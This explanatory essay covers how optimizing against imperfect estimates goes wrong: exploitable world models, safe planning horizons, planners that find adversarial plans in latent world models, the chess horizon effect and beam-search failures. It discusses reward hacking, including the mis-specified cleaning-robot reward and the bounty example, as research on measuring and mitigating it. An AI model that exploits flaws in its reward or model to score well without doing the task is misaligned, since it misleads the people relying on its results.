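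An average error limits regret only very loosely. If the errors at N options have an average size of a, the regret can be as large as N × a, because all the error may be at the one option the agent picks. With a million options, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 from the average alone requires an average error of at most one ten-millionth.

The choice of options to average over also matters. A coauthor of the post replied to Wentworth that two reward functions often seem close only on the behavior that people have in mind when they compare them. As optimization changes the behavior, the match gets worse. For example, an average over what hunters did before the bounty would have included no snake farms.

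Overrating one option can do more harm than underrating one. If the agent's only mistake had been to score the best option at −2, it would have taken the second-best and lost about a millionth. So the agent only needs to avoid overrating any option by much and to have at least one good option that it doesn't underrate by much. If it overrates no option by more than a, and underrates some option C by at most b, then its choice is worth at least V(C) − a − b.

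### Getting the order right

An agent's choice depends only on how it ranks the options, so several researchers have asked when an imperfect estimate puts them in the wrong order. The options are usually *policies*, which are rules that set the probability of each action in each situation. A policy's value is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. An agent can estimate this value with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what follows from each action.

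*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) calls a world model exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one earns more reward in reality and the other earns more in the model. It adapts this definition from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al.), which applied it to wrong reward functions and called them "hackable."

Skalse and colleagues illustrate their definition with a cleaning robot. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the robot only counts clean rooms. It therefore ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above cleaning only the kitchen, worth 3. If the kitchen were worth 2, counting rooms would never put two cleaning plans in the wrong order.

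Even with the kitchen at 3, the wrong ranking may do no harm. A robot with enough time will clean all three rooms, which gives both the highest count and the highest value. It goes wrong only if it has to choose, for example if it has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that nearly every imperfect world model is exploitable if the agent can adjust its policy continuously. Their theorem applies to environments with finitely many situations and actions, with two exceptions. In the *trivial* case, all policies have the same value, either in the model or in reality. In the *equivalent* case, the model and reality rank all policies in the same order. Otherwise, the model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every other policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities.

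The problem remains even if we consider only good policies, because the set of all policies within a fixed amount of the best value contains an open subset, however small that amount is. The set of almost deterministic policies also contains an open subset.

The proof compares the gradients of the real value and the modeled value at each policy. A value's gradient is the direction in which changing the policy's probabilities raises that value fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. A small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order.

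This is avoidable only if the two gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. But a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and the behavior of such a function in a small region determines its behavior everywhere. If the gradients point the same way throughout the subset, they do so for all policies. The model and reality then rank all policies the same way, which is the equivalent case that the theorem excludes.

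Skalse and colleagues had already proved the same result for reward functions. Their proof was simpler because a policy's value is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy collects it, and is therefore linear in the rewards. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed a new proof because a policy's value is not linear in a world model's probabilities.

### What an exploitable model can cost

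A model can be exploitable without misleading the agent at all. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a button that opens a door half the time, and the agent earns 1 if the door opens. Its model is correct except that it gives the second button a 51% chance of working. Consider these three policies, ignoring discounting:

| Policy | True value | Value in the model |
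|---|---|---|
| Always press in the first room, never in the second | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Never press in the first room, press 99% of the time in the second | 0.2475 | 0.2525 |
| Always press in both rooms | 0.5000 | 0.5050 |

The model ranks the top two policies in the wrong order, so it is exploitable. But always pressing both buttons is the best policy in the model and in reality, so an agent that maximizes its estimate has no regret.

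An agent can therefore learn very little from the theorem about how much it stands to lose. Skalse and colleagues similarly write of their own result that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking." They add that an agent will never encounter some wrongly ranked policies. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward function would underrate one.

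If a model estimates every policy's value to within ε, it can rank two policies in the wrong order only if their true values are within 2ε of each other. The policy it ranks highest is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one.

An agent that chooses from a finite list of policies may be able to avoid ranking a worse policy above a better one. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for nearly any such list, some reward function ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair. For instance, it might treat two unequal policies as equal. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that world models have no such guarantee, which they call unfortunate. In their counterexample, one policy earns the full reward in both of two possible situations, a second earns it in only one, and a third never earns it. Every possible world model ranks these three correctly, which is good for the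 agent. The guarantee fails here only because no model's ranking can differ from the true one.

### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

Errors in a world model matter more the further ahead the agent looks. If the discount factor γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent doesn't need to predict anything. As γ approaches 1, the agent relies on longer chains of predictions. A common measure of how far ahead it looks is the *effective horizon*, h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for a γ of 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99.

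The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, is the standard result on how these errors add up. Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and that for every situation and action, the model assigns at most a share δ of the probability to the wrong next situation. Then over a horizon of h steps, the error in any policy's value is at most δh(h − 1). Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples this bound.

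Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the smallest bound that is always valid:

δh(h − 1) / [1 + δ(h − 1)].

The newer proof tracks how much probability the model still puts in the right place. At least a fraction 1 − δ of that probability stays there at each step, so at least (1 − δ)^k remains after k steps. With a δ of 0.01, this lower bound is about 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. The older proof in effect subtracts another full δ at every step, even after none is left.

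The two bounds compare as follows when δ is 0.01:

| Effective horizon | γ | Highest possible value | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 11 | 0.909 | 11 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

Lobel and Parr point out that an agent that finds the best policy in its model loses at most twice this error, which is the 2ε bound again. This limits the loss to 2 out of a possible 11 at a horizon of 11, but only to 99.5 out of a possible 100 at a horizon of 100, where the bound guarantees almost nothing.

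Bhamidipaty and colleagues use the new bound to work out when a model cannot rank policies badly wrong. They set a tolerance, t, and ignore a wrongly ranked pair unless the two policies differ by more than t in reality and by more than t the other way in the model. For a pair to differ that much both ways, the errors in the two values must add up to more than 2t, so at least one of them must exceed t. There can be no such pair while Lobel and Parr's bound is at or below t. Setting the bound equal to t and solving for h gives the *safe horizon*:

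H = [(1 + t) + √((1 − t)² + 4t/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91.

For a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. To plan 101 steps ahead instead of 11, the agent would need a model error of 0.0001 instead of 0.01. But a tolerance of 1 becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because it is a smaller fraction of the reward the agent could earn. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the highest possible value, the safe horizon grows almost in inverse proportion to the error, from about 12 steps at an error of 0.01 to about 112 at 0.001.

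Bhamidipaty and colleagues use an example to prove that any longer horizon would be unsafe in some environment. An agent receives a reward of 1 per step until it falls into a state where it receives nothing forever. It has two actions. One is safe and the other carries a 1% risk of falling at each step, but the model swaps them. At a horizon of 11, the agent takes the risky action, expects a total reward of 11 and gets 10. At a horizon of 100, it expects 100 and gets about 50.

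This loss is so large because the fall is permanent. If the agent could get up after one step, it would lose less than 1 at a horizon of 100. Whether a 1% error per step is tolerable therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can recover from its mistakes, which δ does not measure.

Planning within the safe horizon limits regret to twice the tolerance, rather than to the tolerance itself, because two policies that are nearly tied in the model can differ by more than the tolerance in reality. The agent also can't always shorten its horizon to fit. If its objective depends on rewards 100 steps away, planning with a γ of 0.91 means ignoring most of that objective.

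The theorem also requires the error to be small in every situation and for every action, which raises the same difficulty as the million options. A model that is accurate on average may be badly wrong in a few situations, and a policy that does well in the model may lead to those situations.

In other ways the requirement is too strict. Suppose a robot moves on a fine grid, and its model always predicts a position one square away from the right one. Such a model would be excellent for most purposes, but it puts all its probability in the wrong place, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is only two steps.

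### Inaccurate models that rank well

In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) tested how well inaccurate models rank policies. They start from the fact that regret cannot exceed the error at the chosen policy minus the error at the best one. If the model overrates both policies, or underrates both, by similar amounts, most of the error cancels.

In one experiment, researchers trained 45 policies to make a simulated cheetah run and another 45 to make a simulated two-legged figure walk. For each task they fitted a world model to 500,000 recorded steps, ran every policy in the model for 500 steps at a time, and compared the results with the policies' real scores. The walking model was clearly inaccurate. Real scores ranged from 24 to 171, but the model's ranged only from 25 to 137. Even so, it ranked about 90% of pairs of policies in the right order.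 The cheetah model ranked about 98% of pairs correctly.

This is partly because related policies shared errors. Ariq and Ahmad compared policies saved at different points in the same training run. In the walking task, the difference between two such policies' errors was only 11% as large as the two errors added together. In the cheetah task it was 67%, which means much less of the error canceled out.

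Good rankings over 500 steps suggest that the safe horizon is far too cautious for some tasks. But ranking most pairs of policies correctly did not always keep the top-scoring policy close to the best one. Ariq and Ahmad drew random groups of 8, 16 or 32 policies and picked the one with the highest score in the model. They measured regret, the gap in value between the chosen policy and the best in its group, on a normalized scale. As the groups grew from 8 to 32, average regret in the cheetah task fell from 0.001 to 0.0001. In the walking task, where the model ranked nine pairs in ten correctly, it rose from 0.047 to 0.083. The chosen walking policy may still have improved, since the best policy in a larger group is usually better.

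## Planning with learned models of the world

In the cheetah and walking experiments, the world model ranked a ready-made list of policies. A planner instead generates its own candidates by trying out action sequences in the model, keeping those with good predicted outcomes and looking for better ones nearby. The search can therefore reach sequences unlike any in the training data, where the model's predictions are least reliable.

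### The cross-entropy method

Many recent world models plan from images. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The user supplies an image of the goal. To score an action sequence, the planner runs it through the model and measures the distance between the last predicted state and the latent state of the goal image. This distance, the *predicted cost*, is the estimate U with the sign flipped, so lower is better, and an overrated plan is one whose predicted cost is too low.

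Planners usually look for a low predicted cost with the *cross-entropy method*, or CEM:

1. Draw a few hundred action sequences at random from a normal distribution.
2. Predict where each sequence would end, and compute its predicted cost.
3. Keep the sequences with the lowest predicted costs.
4. Fit a new normal distribution to the sequences just kept, and return to step 1.

After the last round, the agent carries out the average of the sequences that the planner kept. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) lists a typical setup of 30 rounds, 300 sequences per round and five predictions per sequence, for a total of 45,000 predictions per plan. A related method, MPPI, averages all the sequences and gives more weight to those with better predicted outcomes.

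At step 3, the planner keeps sequences with low predicted cost, whether they really end near the goal or the model is wrong about where they end. Step 4 then compounds the mistake. Suppose the model badly overrates 3 of the first 300 sequences. They make up 1% of the draw but 10% of the 30 that the planner keeps, which shifts the next draw toward them. Over many rounds, the search can drift to a region where the model is wrong.

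### Longer planning, worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this drift in three published world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. They stopped the planner after every round and carried out its current plan in a simulator. In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door to reach a point in another room. With DINO-WM, CEM's plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after the usual 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, the same distance measured from the simulator's image, reached its lowest point early and then rose.

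LeWM showed smaller reversals on two other tasks. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, success peaked at 68% and ended at 64%. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, success fell from 80% to 77%.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it does not. The name comes from images that an attacker has adjusted until a classifier gives a confident wrong answer. To measure how often a longer search ends in such plans, they define the *adversarial rate* as the share of problems that the final plan fails, among those the planner solves after at least one round. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, this rate was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six.

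An agent would gain less from stopping earlier than the adversarial rate suggests. On Wall, CEM had a successful plan after at least one round for 122 problems, but its final plans failed on 64 of them. The best single round solved only about 83, so an agent that always stopped at that same round would still have failed on about 39 of the 122.

Restricting every action to the range in the training data raised final success on Wall from 39% to 52%. On Cube it lowered success slightly, to 61%, and left the adversarial rate at 16%. Only 3% of the actions on Cube had been out of range before the restriction. The model was mostly wrong about unusual combinations of ordinary actions, which a limit on single actions cannot exclude.

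### Checking a plan against its own prediction

The model's own predictions are almost no help in detecting a bad plan. Tian and colleagues took plans for problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round and tested whether various scores could distinguish the plans that still worked from those that now failed. They report the probability that a score rates a random working plan as better than a random failing one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. The predicted cost got 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example, a standard test for unfamiliar inputs, got 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other such tests got 0.56 and 0.63.

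These scores fail because they depend on the predicted future, which the search has already optimized to look right. A plan that seems to end at the goal has an ordinary predicted end state, but its actions do not lead there.

The *round-trip check* tests whether a plan's actions are consistent with its predicted states. Tian and colleagues trained a small network on pairs of consecutive recorded states to infer the agent's movement between them. The planner applies this network to its predicted states and compares the inferred movements with the actions in the plan. If the planned action is a move of 10 units but the network infers a move of 5, the mismatch is 5.

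These world models predict only one state for every block of five actions, which complicates the comparison. Moving left and then right can lead to the same place as moving right and then left, so two states cannot reveal the separate actions between them. On TwoRoom, a network that tried to recover each action did no better than guessing the average. A network that recovered only the sum of the five explained 96% of the variation. The check therefore compares sums, and the planner ranks sequences by

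predicted cost + λ × average squared mismatch,

where the planner resets λ every round so that the two terms vary by comparable amounts. A working plan beats a failing one if the failing plan's extra mismatch, multiplied by λ, is larger than its advantage in predicted cost. The check does not have to recognize bad plans in general. It only has to push them down the ranking for the problem at hand, which is an easier job. (*Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) uses a similar comparison for models that generate an action sequence and an imagined future together.)

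The table gives the adversarial rate for each combination, and the share of problems that the final plan solved with and without the check.

| Model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
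| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check helped all seven planners with a high adversarial rate, and five of the gains were statistically significant. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time on Wall and Cube. On Wall, the success rate was 76% with the check, compared with 56% when CEM was stopped at its best round and 61% when plans were penalized if five versions of the model disagreed on them. But success fell for five of the six planners with a low adversarial rate, so a developer should measure that rate before adding the check.

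The check weakens the reversal on Wall but doesn't eliminate it, since success with the check still fell from 76% to 65% when the number of rounds increased from 30 to 60. The small network has errors of its own, and a longer search probably finds them.

An agent can also recover from a bad plan by replanning, which means carrying out part of the plan, looking at the result and planning again. With replanning, the check raised success on Cube from 70% to 81%. On Wall, it made almost no difference (88% and 89%), partly because the published settings for that task stop each search after 10 rounds, just before the plans deteriorate.

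### A mistake in the training data

The large reversal on Wall comes mostly from faulty data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicted only half of each action's true effect on position, and the search settled on actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues retrained the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and success rose to 82%. The same amount of retraining on the faulty positions hardly helped.

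Ordinary testing did not reveal the mistake. The held-out data contained the same wrong positions, so the model's error on it looked normal.

Wall is therefore weak evidence about how much a search will exploit the small, scattered errors of a model trained on sound data. Cube and Reacher are better evidence, since Tian and colleagues report no such fault in either. On Cube, the success rate fell only four percentage points from its peak.

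### Predicted and achieved progress

Other planners greatly overestimate how well their plans will work, but without a clear reversal in actual performance. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) trained a small model on 206 demonstrations of Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The model proposes actions and predicts their results. The planner then picks the best of 256 variations on the proposal. In the best version, the chosen plans were predicted to make an average of 10.9 pixels of progress but actually made 1.2.

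Searching still helped despite this disappointment. The block covered 78.4% of the target on average, against 71.4% when the agent carried out the model's proposals without a search. (The comparison slightly favors the planner, which observed the scene after every action rather than every four.) But the overrating did reduce coverage, which rose by another 12.2 percentage points when Pandya scored the same kind of proposals with the exact simulator instead of the model.

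*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) studied a planner that follows gradients instead of using CEM. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each action would affect the predicted cost, then adjusts all the actions slightly to lower it. At 720 points in a simulated maze, the true cost fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 steps, then rose to 23.4 by step 90. The predicted cost fell throughout, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

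Liu and colleagues then used the same model to rank sets of eight action sequences. The sequence it ranked first was actually the best 27% of the time when the sequences came from recorded runs, but only 12% of the time when they came from the gradient search, which is about chance. A developer who tested the model only on recorded actions would have greatly overestimated how well it ranked the plans produced by the search.

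Their remedy is to search less and start from better plans. A separate network, trained on recorded runs, proposes sequences, and the planner improves each one with five gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal. The planner then uses the sequence that the world model rates best. Success in the maze rose from 67.6% to 89.1%, with one twenty-sixth of the computation. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps on one of the models, success was 84.0% with no steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty.

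### When more search helps

A wider search can also greatly raise success without any change to the score. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) compared a small search, with 5 rounds of 64 sequences, to the usual 30 rounds of 300. They also carried out every sequence from the last round to see which ones worked. The table gives their success rates for JEPA-WM without replanning.

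| Task | Search | Plan carried out | At least one final sequence works | Top-ranked sequence | Random final sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 62% | 90% | 56% | 34% |
| PointMaze | Usual | 77% | 92% | 76% | 77% |
| Push-T | Small | 13% | 26% | 18% | 2% |
| Push-T | Usual | 67% | 69% | 67% | 67% |
| Wall | Small | 27% | 36% | 30% | 4% |
| Wall | Usual | 74% | 84% | 74% | 72% |

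On Push-T, the small search rarely found a sequence that worked, so searching further helped the planner. After the usual search, the top-ranked sequence was no better than a random one from the last round. By then the planner had selected on the same score 30 times, and the remaining differences in score were almost useless for choosing among the sequences.

The score can also introduce error, because it assumes that distance between latent states is a good measure of distance from the goal. To separate this from prediction error, Zhang and Li scored the small search's final sequences on the images they actually led to. On PointMaze, this removed most of the regret, so the regret came mainly from prediction errors. On Push-T, it removed little, so even a perfect world model would barely have improved the choice.

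Zhang and Li's results on Wall seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues. Even with DINO-WM, success rose from 16% with the small search to 65% with the usual one. However, Zhang and Li used a version of DINO-WM released with JEPA-WM, not the original. They also compared only two search sizes, so they could have missed a peak in between.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, devised a test of whether a failed plan calls for more search or a better model. They built problems from recorded demonstrations, so each had a known working solution, and scored that solution with the model. If the solution scores better than every sequence the planner tried, the search missed it. Otherwise, the model has overrated one of those sequences or underrated the solution, and more search is unlikely to help.

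On Push-T, the search missed a solution with a lower predicted cost than the plan it chose in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and in 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a door, this happened in none of DINO-WM's 67 failures. The solutions there had a true cost of zero, but DINO-WM predicted a cost of about 0.58 for them, compared with 0.32 for the plans CEM chose.

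The test also gave a good idea of what a larger search would do. With four times as many sequences per round, the number of Push-T problems solved out of 96 rose from 62 to 70 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 problems, but the number solved with DINO-WM went from 45 to 43. (With JEPA-WM it rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.)

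Jia and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the size of the model's errors with the true differences between plans. Suppose the errors in predicted cost average zero, have a typical size σ and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and do not depend on the true costs. Suppose also that the solution's true cost is lower than that of all n other sequences by at least Δ. Then the solution has the lowest predicted cost with at least 95% probability if

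Δ ≥ σ√(8 ln(2(n + 1)/0.05)).

Δ has to be about 8.7σ with 320 sequences and about 10.1σ with 9,000. So if σ stayed the same, searching 28 times as many sequences would require only a slightly more accurate model.

But CEM changes the distribution it samples from each round, and σ may change too. The errors can grow as the search moves away from the training data, and the true differences between sequences shrink as the sequences become more alike. Tian and colleagues saw the combined effect on Wall, where 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two sequences carried over to their true costs after 10 rounds, and 44% after 20.

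### Why equal average error can give unequal plans

Developers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error, which includes errors that don't affect the task. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe each state, six matter to the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six describe distractions. They added random noise to a perfect model's predictions. When the noise was only in the distractions, the model's total error was 0.151 and the agent reached the goal 97% of the time. When most of the noise was in the numbers that matter, the total error was 0.152 and the agent reached the goal 37% of the time.

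They propose measuring *decision-relevant prediction error* instead. The developer runs the model 10 steps ahead from many starting states and averages

Σ wⱼ (predicted value of j − actual value of j)²,

where j runs over the numbers that describe the state, and the weight wⱼ is zero for those that do not affect the decision. Among 48 noisy models, ranking by this measure almost perfectly matched ranking by success, with a correlation of −0.98. For total error, the correlation was −0.32. Errors in the relevant numbers also did more harm when the planner looked further ahead, as the simulation lemma would lead one to expect.

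The measure is seriously limited because the developer has to know which numbers matter, and this depends on the task. Wang and colleagues changed a task so that a color that had been a distraction showed which of two goals was safe, and the success rate of a model with noise in that color dropped from 97% to 82%.

Decision-relevant error is also an average, so it can miss rare events. One model was trained on random actions, which seldom led to picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that the agent carries the key after picking it up, and planning with it never reached the goal. Among seven trained models, the one with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. The measure worked well for noise that the experimenters added evenly, but it has not yet worked for the errors that training produces.

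Models that plan from images show some evidence of the same mismatch. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes three versions of LeWM on TwoRoom. The more accurate versions were better at reaching nearby goals, but the least accurate was best at reaching distant ones.

### Retraining on the states the planner visits

If a search leads to states the model has never seen, a natural remedy is to train the model on them. *Online world modeling* does this in a loop. The planner makes a plan with the current model, the agent carries it out in the real environment or a simulator, and the developer adds the outcome to the training data and retrains the model. Engineers do much the same when they refit a surrogate.

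In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested this loop on DINO-WM with a gradient planner. They compared it with *adversarial world modeling*, which needs no simulator. For each recorded step, the developer finds the small change to the state and action that most increases the model's prediction error. The model then trains to predict the recorded outcome in spite of that change. These are the success rates, with replanning:

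| Task | Original model, gradients | After online modeling, gradients | After adversarial modeling, gradients | Original model, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Online modeling helped on only one of the three tasks and did not narrow the gap between predicted and true cost. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not the main problem. A gradient planner depends on how the predicted cost changes with each action, and in the original model that cost had many false dips where the planner could get stuck. Adversarial training smoothed out these dips by teaching the model to predict the same outcome when an action changes slightly. That prediction is slightly wrong, since the outcome would usually change a little too, and they found that changes that are too large can make planning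 worse.

More data did help Pandya's model. Pandya randomly altered the demonstrators' actions, ran the altered actions in the simulator and added them to the training data. The planner's average coverage rose from 43.8% to 78.4%, and its regret on a shared set of candidate plans fell by nearly two-thirds. Without the extra data, planning was much worse than carrying out the model's proposals directly, which covered 72.1%. The original model was trained only on actions the demonstrators chose, so it had little basis for evaluating the alternatives that a planner must compare. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) likewise reports better plans after training a model to compare recorded actions with alternatives.

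Together, these results suggest that new data helps most when the model was trained on too few kinds of action. If it was trained on many kinds and its predictions still change erratically with small changes in the actions, more data of the same sort may help little.

### Why only some tasks show a reversal

Nearly every imperfect world model ranks some pair of policies wrongly, so misranking alone cannot explain why some planners show a reversal and others do not. The task alone cannot explain it either, because results on the same task vary with the model and the planner. On Wall, CEM's adversarial rate was 52% with DINO-WM and 14% with JEPA-WM, and switching from CEM to MPPI raised the JEPA-WM rate to 32%. On PointMaze, Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap between predicted and true cost when planning with CEM, but a large and growing gap when planning with gradients.

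Jia and colleagues propose the best-supported explanation, which is that a planner does badly when the model's errors are large compared with the true differences between plans. They tested this by storing the numbers in the Push-T models with less and less precision while keeping the task and planner the same. The model's scoring caused 22% of DINO-WM's failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits per number, and 100% at 3 bits.

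The effect of more search probably also depends on how much the planner can still improve. On Push-T, almost none of the sequences left after Zhang and Li's small search worked, so there was a lot of room for improvement. Planners that start from good proposals have less to gain from further search and can lose more. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one such planner, INTACT, on Reacher, a task with a jointed arm. INTACT succeeded 100% of the time with about 3% of the usual search, but only 85% of the time with all of it. On the same task, LeWM, which starts from random sequences, needed 80% of the usual search to match its performance with the full search.

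Some failures that look like exploitation occur even when the model's predictions are perfect. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the world model with the real simulator, which makes no errors, and let the planner look five steps ahead. The planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. Getting closer to a distant target within five steps is not always the right way to reach it.

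So far, nobody has shown how to predict a reversal from a model's ordinary test results. When Tian and colleagues corrected a setting in LeWM's TwoRoom model, its error on held-out data fell by four-fifths, but its adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. They could, however, tell which planners had a high adversarial rate by carrying out the plan after every round on a separate set of about 50 problems, which they had for ten of the combinations.

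## Cut-off searches and approximate checks

A chess program doesn't need a learned model of its world, because the rules determine exactly what each move does. Its estimates are still wrong, because it cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game. A traditional program looks a fixed number of half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and scores each position it reaches, for example by counting the pieces on each side. It then works backward, taking the highest score available on its own turns and assuming the lowest on its opponent's. This procedure, called *minimax*, would play perfectly if the scores at the cut-off were exact.

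### The horizon effect

In 1973 Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, described how cutting off its search can lead a chess program to throw pieces away. He called this the *horizon effect*.

Suppose a program searches five half-moves ahead, and its opponent can capture a bishop, worth three pawns, on the fourth. Nothing can save the bishop, but the program can first offer a pawn that its opponent is forced to take. This delays the loss of the bishop to the sixth half-move, beyond the range of the search. The search now shows a loss of 1 instead of 3, so the program gives up the pawn. On its next turn it faces the same choice and gives up another. If it has three pawns to offer, it loses all three and then the bishop, for a total of 6.

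Searching seven half-moves ahead doesn't help. The program must now give up two pawns to delay the bishop's capture past the cut-off, but losing 2 points still scores better than losing 3. The delay loses as much material as the bishop is worth only when the search reaches nine half-moves. The search favors moves that push losses past the cut-off, just as it favored programs that never halt.

Claude Shannon recommended in 1950 that programs score only quiet positions, with no captures pending. Programs now do this with *quiescence search*, which continues past the cut-off until no captures remain. This exposes the trick with the pawns if the bishop is already under attack at the cut-off, but it can still miss a slower threat.

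### When looking further ahead gives worse moves

Deeper search can also make a program's decisions worse when no move delays anything. Around 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found simple model games in which this happens. Nau called the effect *pathology*, and Judea Pearl later analyzed its causes.

In one such game, every position offers two moves and is either a win or a loss under perfect play. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent. Suppose the positions at the cut-off are independent and 61.8% are wins for the player to move. The proportion is then the same at every depth, since 1 − 0.618² = 0.618. Suppose also that the program evaluates each position at the cut-off correctly 90% of the time.

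In a lost position, both moves lead to positions that the opponent wins. The program mistakes the position for a win if it misjudges either of them, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. This is the optimizer's curse again, because taking the better of two estimates selects for errors. The program misjudges won positions only 7% of the time, but its overall error rate still rises from 10% to 11.7%. Each further half-move tends to add error.

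The table gives the chance that the program picks the right move when only one of its two moves wins. If the two moves look equally good, it picks at random. In the last column, 30% of positions end the game immediately, and the program always recognizes who has won.

| Half-moves searched | No early endings | 30% of positions end the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 93% |
| 3 | 86% | 95% |
| 5 | 81% | 96% |
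| 7 | 75% | 97% |
| 9 | 69% | 98% |
| 11 | 63% | 99% |

Early endings help because the program makes no errors in those positions. Without them, each half-move multiplies small errors by about 1.24 on average. In this game, errors shrink only if more than about 19% of positions are endings.

Chess programs do not usually show this pathology. In experiments Ken Thompson published in 1982, versions of the program Belle that searched deeper played better. Pearl suggested that one reason is that chess games can end early, since a blunder can lose the game in a few moves. Neighboring positions in real games are also alike. A player with an extra queen will usually still have it a few moves later, so a strong position leads mostly to other strong positions. In the model game, by contrast, a position's value depends on a set of unrelated outcomes. Deeper search is also more likely to help when evaluations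 become more accurate near the end of the game, or when scores have many possible values instead of just "win" and "loss."

These features make pathology less common but don't rule it out. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau and colleagues found that looking further ahead sometimes led to worse decisions in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle.

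### The most probable translation

A much larger reversal occurred in machine translation. A translation model assigns a probability to each next word, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole translation, which developers used as their estimate of quality. This estimate is learned, unlike a count of chess pieces, but the experiment described here changed only the search. There are far too many possible translations to score them all, so programs use *beam search*, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the few most probable partial ones at each step.

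Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to complete the search. Adding a word always lowers a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation less probable than the best complete one found so far. They tested it by translating 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality at the time, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human translation.

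| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1 partial translation | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Keep 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Complete search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

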